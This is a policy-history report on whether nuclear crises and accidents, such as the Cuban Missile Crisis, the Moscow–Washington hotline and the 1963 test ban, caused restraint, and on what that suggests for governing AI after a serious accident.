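# Nuclear crises and accidents that produced restraint, and what they suggest for AI

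## Background: crises, accidents and restraint in nuclear history

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Reactors failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The Cuban crisis was followed by a partial ban on nuclear tests, and the reactor accidents were followed by the cancellation or closure of power plants. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and people who find that worry excessive, now use these events to predict the effects of a serious AI accident. Their predictions depend on how much the crisis and accidents contributed to these limits and on what drawbacks the limits had, and neither is obvious.

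### Two nuclear histories

Nuclear weapons and nuclear electricity rely on the same physics, but their politics have little in common. The actors in the history of weapons are states, which compete, keep most of what they know secret, and are reluctant to limit themselves unless their rivals do the same. This history includes the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Moscow–Washington hotline and test ban that followed in 1963, the war scare of 1983, and the crises that sped up the arms race.

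Utilities (the companies that build and run power plants), the regulators who license them, and voters make the decisions about nuclear power. A country can stop building reactors without other countries' agreement, because it can burn coal or gas instead, and a utility can stop because it has run out of money. The history of nuclear power includes the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the choices of France, Sweden, Italy and Germany to build, close or reconsider their plants. Results from this history may not apply to nuclear weapons, or the reverse, because frightened voters can close a reactor but can't make a rival government sign a treaty.

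Chernobyl fits its category least well. The Soviet state ran the plant and at first hid the accident, much as it would have hidden a military one, and the fallout made it a diplomatic matter. The civilian and military histories also share an institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes the proposal as both an offer to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, and an attempt to make the technology respectable despite its risks. She adds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on a disagreement about where peaceful use ended. The line between the two histories is therefore partly political, but it is clear enough for sorting cases.

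### Restraint, escalation, warning shots and overshoot

In this report, a crisis is a confrontation between states that brings war close, and an accident is an unintended failure of a technical system. Either can lead to restraint, which here means a limit that governments or firms accept on building, testing, deploying or using a technology, whether by treaty, law, private decision or loss of investment. The treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere is an example. Loss of investment counts because banks can stop a reactor by refusing to lend. The hotline does not strictly count, because it limited no weapon. Diplomats call such agreements confidence-building measures because they lower the risk that rivals misunderstand each other.

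Escalation is the opposite response, in which a state or firm builds or deploys more of the dangerous technology, or builds it faster. If Moscow enlarged its long-range missile force because it had backed down over Cuba, that was escalation. As with restraint, the term applies only if the crisis or accident caused the change.

A warning shot is an event that does limited or no harm but makes a much larger future harm believable to the public and to governments. For example, few people could point to any injury from the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985, but it made a 1974 theory about the danger to human health very hard to dismiss. Some writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it to mean a situation in which AI visibly causes significant but not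 catastrophic damage. That would exclude a laboratory demonstration that hurt nobody, which the wider definition includes.

Overshoot is restraint that does more harm than it can be expected to prevent, or that continues after the reason for it has gone. A country would overshoot if it replaced sound reactors with coal plants whose smoke killed more people than the reactors could be expected to kill. Overshoot is hard to judge mostly because it depends on how likely the accident is. Suppose a limit costs $2 billion a year and prevents an accident that would cost $50 billion. If the chance of that accident is one in a thousand each year, the limit saves an average of $50 million a year, far less than it costs. If the chance is one in ten, it saves $5 billion a year and is well worth the money. Two people who agree on every fact about the limit can therefore still disagree about whether it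 is overshoot, because they disagree about the probability.

### Why most scares change little

Many scares lead to no new policy. The standard explanation comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, events and statistics compete for the attention of people in government. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work on proposals, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and the balance of power among parties and interest groups. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon calls the people who wait for such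 periods with a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) stresses that a solution usually has to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention moves on faster than anyone can design a law. Most windows of opportunity for new policy close before anyone has used them. A shock also tends to hold attention only if it confirms a worry that was, in Kingdon's phrase, "already in the back of people's minds". According to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, American support for new gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month.

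Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez tanker wreck ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results; its harm was invisible, and opinion on nuclear power was already divided. A later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most such events change which issues dominate a field. Whether a law follows is much less predictable, and depends on the type of event and on who is already organised, since some groups work to widen the issue and others to contain it.

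Kingdon's scheme is easy to apply in hindsight, because once a law has passed, one can readily find three streams that met. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of his book and report a persistent complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without sharing its definitions. The scheme is more useful for asking which proposals already existed when the crisis came, and who had put them forward, than for prediction.

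### Five conditions for an international agreement

Kingdon wrote about a single government. A treaty needs several to move together, and a comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and recent pandemics proposes five conditions that make it more likely that a warning shot will produce one:

- Existing institutions: a body that governments already trust can call a meeting and draft a text quickly. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA when Chernobyl exploded, and two conventions were ready within five months.
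- Clear attribution: Chernobyl's fallout led back to one reactor. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute, and the dispute hampered cooperation.
- Harm across borders: Three Mile Island did no damage abroad, and other countries studied it without signing anything.
- Political alignment: the governments and industries that could block an agreement must see some advantage in it, or at least no great loss.
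- Available solutions: there must be something specific to agree on, which states can put into effect soon.

The ozone case met all five. The United Nations Environment Programme had a framework for negotiation. The chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes for the harmful gases and stopped opposing regulation. The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, backed a strong treaty. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after news of the ozone hole. COVID-19 did far more harm, and the World Health Organization was already in place, but the resulting treaty took over three years to negotiate, lacks direct enforcement and does not include the United States.

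These conditions are plausible, but nobody has rigorously tested them. They come from a few famous cases, and some of them overlap. Political alignment is especially hard to test, because the best evidence that states were aligned is often that they signed the agreement their alignment is supposed to explain.

### Three checks on the claim that a crisis caused restraint

A limit that follows a crisis might have come anyway. Three checks help, and each has a hole that another partly fills.

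The analysis starts with the trend before the event. In an invented country, utilities ordered 50 reactors in year 1 and then cut their orders by about a fifth every year because electricity demand was weak. An accident happened at the end of year 5. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Year | Orders if the accident changes nothing | Orders if the accident speeds up the decline |
|---|---|---|
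| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 (accident) | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 |

In the first scenario, reactor orders were already declining and the accident has no effect on them. Utilities order 168 reactors in the five years before the accident and 54 in the five years after, so a newspaper could truthfully report that orders fell by two thirds after the accident. In the second scenario, utilities order only 17 reactors in the later period, a fall of 151. The existing trend accounts for 114 of that fall, and the accident caused the other 37, or about a quarter.

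The choice of what to count can make the error worse. Reactor building can be measured by orders, construction starts or completions, and the same slowdown can appear many years later in one measure than in another. Suppose orders in the invented country rose until year 1 and then fell, and each plant takes six years to finish. Completions then peak in year 7 and fall from year 8. Anyone who counts completions will see the industry grow until shortly after the accident and then shrink, though utilities had begun ordering fewer reactors long before the accident.

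Bankoff, cited in *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan*, makes the same point about history in general, treating disasters as triggers that "accelerate processes of change already underway in society". But a trend line assumes that the old decline would have continued, and slumps do end. If the utilities would have returned to the market in year 8 but the accident kept them away, the first check would miss the accident's largest effect.

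The remedy is to look at comparable places that did not have the accident, or did not react to it. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale for floods, storms and other natural hazards in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They took 85 countries that had scored their own progress on disaster policy from 1 to 5, and compared average scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual for them had not improved more; the correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Between 2007 and 2011, Australia's death toll from such events was nearly three times its long-term average and Canada's was less than half, yet policy barely changed in either country.

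Some 63 of the 85 countries in that study reported improvement, which shows why the comparison is needed. A researcher who looked only at one country hit by a bad flood would most likely have found better policy afterwards and credited the flood. The study has limits as evidence about nuclear power. Governments graded themselves, the period was short, and a parliament cannot ban storms as it can ban a technology. The study also compares averages, which can obscure differences between countries. Chile changed its policies a great deal, while Japan, with similarly severe disasters, hardly changed its policies at all. Still, the study should lower confidence that harm automatically produces reform.

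The last check is to read decision-makers' own records. Minutes, letters and drafts can reveal whether a proposal existed before the crisis, who had opposed it, and whether the opponents gave the crisis as their reason for giving way. For an event with no obvious comparison, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, these records may be most of the evidence. They are also biased. A leader may prefer to claim to have learned from a near-disaster, and a utility may prefer to blame an accident when it cancels a plant it can no longer afford. Private papers written at the time deserve more weight than memoirs, but governments may keep those about nuclear weapons closed for decades.

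### How AI came to be compared with nuclear technology

The comparison moved into mainstream politics in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of experts signed a Statement on AI Risk that ranked controlling AI alongside preventing nuclear war. Röhrlich lists the usual objections to the comparison, which are that states held the dangerous nuclear technologies in the 1950s whereas industry leads AI, and that AI has had no Hiroshima to demonstrate the worst case. She also thinks the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb is too simple. Creating the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the war.

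*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw explicit lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, including the years from 1944 to 1951, when serious people proposed handing atomic energy to an international body. The second is international security and strategy, where scholars adapt ideas such as deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, where much of the argument is over an "IAEA for AI" and how anyone could verify limits on software. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, a relatively new area that borrows from the licensing, liability and incident reporting of nuclear power. Most work in the first three areas draws on the history of weapons, while reactor accidents matter mainly to the fourth.

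Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI keeps much of its value despite the differences that critics often say make it worthless. Hatz accepts that AI is general-purpose, mostly software, largely private and fast-moving, but argues that nuclear strategy still supplies a vocabulary for describing rivalry, including the ways in which AI rivalry is different. Past failures also serve as warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably be rejected for the same reason. Radical schemes are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once considered schemes as radical as the Baruch Plan.

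That defence doesn't cover every use of the analogy. A forecast that an AI accident would halt AI, as Three Mile Island supposedly halted reactors, is a causal claim, so it is justified only if the same causes would operate in both cases. If American utilities stopped ordering reactors because the public was frightened, the forecast depends on whether a frightened public could also stop AI firms. If utilities stopped because electricity demand had weakened and borrowing had become expensive, the accident is a poor guide, and the better comparison is with whatever might make AI unprofitable.

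## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Moscow–Washington hotline

The first agreement the superpowers signed after the Cuban Missile Crisis created a telegraph line between their capitals. The line was cheap, the agreement limited no weapons, and both governments had proposed something similar before the crisis. The case therefore shows fairly clearly how a scare can help turn an existing proposal into an agreement.

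### October 1962

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to the State Department's outline *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the aim was to deter an American invasion, after an American-backed attempt at the Bay of Pigs had failed. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to stop more weapons from reaching the island, and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

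The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. Soviet cargo ships turned back, but crews there kept building the missile sites. Kennedy told his advisers on the morning of 26 October that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out, according to minutes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*. Allison (2022) recalls in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

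Some of the danger came from people neither leader was directing. On 27 October, air-defence troops in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not authorised the attack, according to Laicie Heeley, one of the experts the nuclear-security organisation NTI (2022) asked about the crisis. The same day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew another U-2 into Soviet airspace, ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) quotes Khrushchev's complaint to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

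The worst incident happened at sea, and the Americans did not know about it at the time. The US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, to signal them to surface. Washington had sent the signalling procedure to Moscow, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The Americans had not told the submarine crews, and each submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October the submarine B-59 surfaced to charge its batteries, and American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired cannon around it. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently concluded that war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff,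 saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down.

The evidence for this story is weaker than many retellings suggest. Savitsky's panic seems well supported, but how close he came to firing is much less certain. Arkhipov spoke about the incident publicly only once, in 1997, and he described the planes and the glare without mentioning his own role or any order to prepare a nuclear weapon. The submariners who reported that order had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the submarine commanders also left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, and Russia has not declassified documents on the operation.

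Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the crisis with a trade, half of which they kept secret. Khrushchev publicly agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba. On the night of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within "four or five months". Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding three days later but insisted that nobody mention a connection with Cuba.

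The United States took down the last Jupiter in Turkey on 24 April 1963. The historian Philip Nash, cited by the National Security Archive (2023), calls the swap the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War because both sides dismantled working nuclear missiles. The restraint was real but modest, since Washington replaced the Jupiters with submarine missiles, which were harder to attack. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, altered Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir to hide the deal and did not admit it until 1989. For years, the public record therefore overstated how much firmness, rather than bargaining, had resolved the crisis.

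### Eleven hours for a letter

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay there. The times on the surviving copies show that the offer took hours to reach Washington. A messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy translated it and sent it as a telegram dated 7 p.m., which is the version in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). According to the source note in the State Department's collection, the first part reached Washington at 6 p.m. local time and the last at 9 p.m.

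Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington, so the full letter took a little over eleven hours to arrive, which matches Allison's figure. If the telegram's date is a good guide, translation took about two of those hours. Encoding, transmission and decoding took most of the rest.

A second letter on 27 October also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy's advisers did not know how to interpret it. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy lists possible explanations, including a coup in the Kremlin or enormous pressure on Khrushchev. The advisers had no quick way to ask Khrushchev which letter he meant.

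Both governments looked for faster ways to communicate, and they negotiated partly through the news. On 26 October Alexander Fomin, a counselor at the Soviet embassy, invited the ABC correspondent John Scali to an urgent lunch, outlined a settlement and gave him his home telephone number. Two days later Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance by radio. Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he says in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). The White House released his reply to the public at 4:35 p.m., almost half an hour before the time on the telegram to Moscow.

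### An idea that both sides had already proposed

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the problem but reached no conclusive results. A hotline was also suggested that year but was not adopted, according to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). The magazine editor Jess Gorkin lobbied Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev for one, but officials in both countries objected, as 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* recounts.

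In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty. On 16 July the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft. Both governments had therefore proposed a version of the hotline three months before the crisis. But both drafts were plans for general and complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate the communications measures from the rest of its programme.

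On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis ended, the United States gave a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva. The paper listed several measures to reduce the risk of war, including the direct link between Moscow and Washington, which governments could adopt together or one at a time. The link was meant for emergencies in general, and the United States saw no need to define in advance every situation in which a leader might use it. These two choices removed most of the issues that diplomats might have spent years arguing about.

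Once Moscow accepted the proposal, the remaining talks moved quickly. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in Geneva on 20 June, and it took effect the same day. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader measures would follow. The partial test ban came later that summer.

### A teletype, not a red telephone

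The Moscow–Washington hotline used teletypes, machines that print text typed at the other end, and the American terminal was in the Pentagon. Many people imagine a red telephone on the president's desk, and even Allison, a leading scholar of the crisis, describes the hotline as a secret telephone connection. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* (2013) traces the myth partly to the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, both from 1964.

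Messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and served as a backup if the cable failed. Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the recipient, so each supplied the other with four machines that could print its alphabet. Written messages were more practical than a telephone call because the recipient's translators could work from a fixed text instead of interpreting a frightened leader's words as he spoke.

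The encryption was simple but strong. A Norwegian-made machine combined the message with random characters on a punched paper tape, and the recipient used a matching tape to recover the text. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and gave copies to the other government's embassy in its own capital. Neither had to reveal a cipher that it used elsewhere. A stamp on the side of each roll made tampering visible, because nobody could rewind the paper with exactly the same tension, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024).

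The Soviet Union paid to rent the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the section from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section between Helsinki and London. The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the crisis. Washington's first message was the "quick brown fox" typing test, which uses every letter of the English alphabet. Moscow replied with a test message in Russian, which the American operators could not understand.

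### From the 1967 war to the 1971 agreements

The hotline had its first serious use in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and Egypt, Syria and Jordan, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first message on the first morning of the war, and President Lyndon Johnson later used the line to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The official American commentary on the memorandum that set up the hotline cites these exchanges as evidence of its value.

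Miller gives a less favorable account of the episode. Some messages were reassuring, but as the fighting continued Kosygin also used the hotline to press Johnson over Israel's military operations and warned that events could lead to a clash between the superpowers. Jimmy Carter later said he had also used it to send a very tough message. Leaders can use the hotline to threaten each other quickly, as well as to reassure. The public record of its use is patchy, so claims that it prevented any particular war are hard to check.

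Washington and Moscow kept the hotline through every change in their relations. On 30 September 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, and an annex to the agreement provided for keeping the original circuits until the new ones worked. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines. The teletypes went out of service a few years later, and a fibre-optic system with email followed in 2008. Operators on both sides test the link every hour. The link was not designed to survive a nuclear war, which Miller regards as a weakness, since leaders might need it most to stop a war that had already started.

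The 1971 upgrade came with a second agreement, on nuclear accidents. The two governments promised to maintain safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. They also promised to notify each other immediately if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear detonation, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Each would give advance notice of missile launches that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The hotline was to carry the urgent messages. The agreement filled in part of what the 1962 working paper had deliberately left open, by specifying some of the situations in which the two governments had to contact each other.

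### What the crisis added

A hotline would probably have appeared sometime in the following decade even without the Cuban Missile Crisis. Before October 1962, both governments had already accepted the general idea, the technology was ordinary, and attention to the risk of accidental war was growing. But the proposal had made little progress since 1958, and after the crisis it went from working paper to functioning link in under nine months. The most plausible explanation is that the crisis overcame indifference by giving leaders a recent, personal reason to want the link and diplomats a reason to stop tying it to disarmament.

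The timing and content of the American paper are better documentary evidence for this than later official praise for the lesson of Cuba. The hotline between the United States and China offers a rough comparison. Miller finds it odd that the two countries took nearly three decades to set it up. Without a scare like Cuba, an equally cheap idea could evidently wait a very long time. This one comparison can't settle the matter, since relations with China differed in many other ways.

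The hotline had been proposed before the crisis, which opened what Kingdon calls a policy window for adopting it. It was unusually easy to adopt because it cost only as much as some machines and a cable lease, needed no on-site inspection, and gave neither side a military advantage. It is good evidence that a crisis can speed up a measure held back mainly by inattention, but not that a crisis can overcome opposition from an army, an industry or a rival government that expects to lose from a limit.

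The hotline put no limits on testing, building or deploying weapons, and the Soviet missile force grew greatly afterward. It also addressed only part of the danger of 1962. A faster link would have let Kennedy ask Khrushchev about his two letters, but neither leader could have used it to reach Savitsky, and Khrushchev still would not have known that a local commander was about to shoot down an American plane. Preventing those incidents required better control of forces and rules between the militaries themselves, which is partly why the two navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972.

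There is a case for slower messages. Juliette Kayyem, another expert in NTI's collection, attributes Kennedy's success largely to buying time. A leader who receives an instant threat may feel he has to answer instantly. Miller accepts that a hotline can do harm when haste is the danger, but still considers it worth having as insurance. That seems right, because a leader with a fast line can still choose to wait.

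### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The problem has been getting Chinese officials to respond, rather than the equipment. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land in China. By American accounts, Chinese officials took about twelve hours to respond to the US embassy's calls, slightly longer than Khrushchev's letter had taken to reach Washington in 1962.

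In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military talks, and American officials told reporters that Chinese commanders were not taking the Pentagon's calls. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication that November.

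These refusals had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been waiting for instructions, since few would want to commit their government before the leadership had settled its position. In 2023 Beijing used the refusal to send a message. Many Western analysts also think Beijing sees crisis lines as making American patrols near its coast safer, when it would rather discourage them. If so, better equipment would not make Beijing more willing to answer.

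In the 1963 hotline agreement, Moscow and Washington each promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. This required someone to be on duty at the terminal at all hours who knew whom to alert. After the Cuban crisis, both governments also believed that an unanswered message could be worse for both of them than an unwelcome conversation. In 1985 William Ury, a negotiation scholar, proposed going further by creating permanent crisis centres. Their staff would talk every day, so that they would have some practice before they had to explain an emergency to each other.

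## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Unlike the hotline agreement, the treaty limited weapons. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left governments free to test underground. The campaign for a test ban began after an accident in the Pacific, eight years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, though many accounts treat the treaty as the main product of that crisis.

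### Castle Bravo and the fallout campaign

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, while the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* gives it as 8. Although the test was deliberate, Bravo is included among the accidents because the explosion was much larger than planned.

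The reef made the error much worse. The bomb vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, which came down as radioactive debris, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb more than three times as powerful in 1961, but it produced far less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. After Bravo, American forces evacuated more than 200 people from nearby atolls, but those on Rongelap and Utirik had to wait two days.

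Washington might have kept all this quiet if a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, had not been 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed. The Navy had drawn the zone to stop foreigners from observing the test, not to protect health. The 23 men aboard reached port on 14 March with burns and their hair falling out. A Tokyo newspaper broke the story, as the magazine Distillations recounts, while the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American bomb tests, called the explosion "routine". One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver ailment that radiation may have aggravated. The American government gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests.

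Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests there. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium because the Soviet Union could use it to catch up. President Eisenhower was less sure. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified records, quotes his complaint in May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

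Public fear soon centred on strontium-90, a radioactive element that falls on farmland and gets into food. The Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, supported a test ban, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject.

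### A moratorium without a treaty

The three nuclear powers held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put the United States under pressure to do the same. Before answering, Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. All three powers rushed through their last tests, then stopped in the autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

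The moratorium lasted almost three years, although it rested only on parallel announcements. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. France had made no such promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. By that spring the negotiators were close to a partial agreement, and they hoped to settle the remaining issues at a summit in Paris in May. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

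John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and soon came under pressure to resume nuclear testing. Some in the military claimed that the Soviets were testing secretly, and the head of the CIA told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". A panel of scientists saw no urgent need to resume, but in a Gallup poll that July, Americans approved of testing by two to one, despite seven years of campaigning over fallout.

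On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev broke the testing moratorium by resuming atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months. One Soviet diplomat defended the decision by pointing out, correctly, that the United States had tested far more often. The moratorium had therefore preserved an American lead. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion, so testing was escalating within weeks of the Soviet breach. "What choice did we have?" he asked his UN ambassador. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962, and the nuclear powers held a record 178 tests of all kinds that year (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

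### Earthquakes, explosions and inspectors

The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. A test in the open air is hard to hide because distant instruments can pick up the flash, the pressure wave and the radioactive debris. An underground test may show up only as a tremor. A large explosion stands out, but a small one resembles a small earthquake, and those are common. The only way to be certain about a suspicious tremor was to send inspectors to the site.

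Two findings soon made underground tests seem harder to detect than the Geneva scientists had thought. American underground tests in late 1958 suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than anyone had assumed. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND research institute, worked out that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity. In theory this could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. But the cavity was a serious practical obstacle, since hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take one of about a million cubic metres. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that inspectors might have to check about 1,715 tremors a year to have a reasonable chance of catching small tests.

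Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and they had classified the work so strictly that several years passed before a review found the mistake. Soviet negotiators, who had challenged the figures from the beginning, were right about the earthquakes. For most of the negotiations, the Americans asked for more inspections than the evidence justified.

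Both sides eventually accepted that inspectors could visit only a sample of suspicious events. In 1960 the Americans proposed to inspect 20% of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, or about 20 a year, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited one. A country that cheated once would then have a 20% chance of being caught. The chance would rise to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) after five tests and 89% after ten. With only three inspections a year, the corresponding figures are 3%, 14% and 26%, so the Americans had reason to want more than three. But the number of inspections needed depends on the number of tremors. If there were 50 tremors instead of 100, ten inspections would provide as much protection as twenty had, which helps explain why Washington could lower its demand after the new data arrived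 in 1962.

| Date | Inspections a year sought by the United States and Britain | Inspections a year accepted by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | 0 |

In January 1963 the two sides were closer than the table shows. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviets would not discuss more than three. Khrushchev said he had already made a large concession because an American diplomat, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviets that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter supported him.

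Moscow's stated objection was that inspectors would be spies. The charge was partly fair, since Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev also had Soviet weakness to hide, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered it. Conservatives in Congress thought the proposed checks too lax, so every concession that might satisfy Moscow made a treaty harder to get through the Senate.

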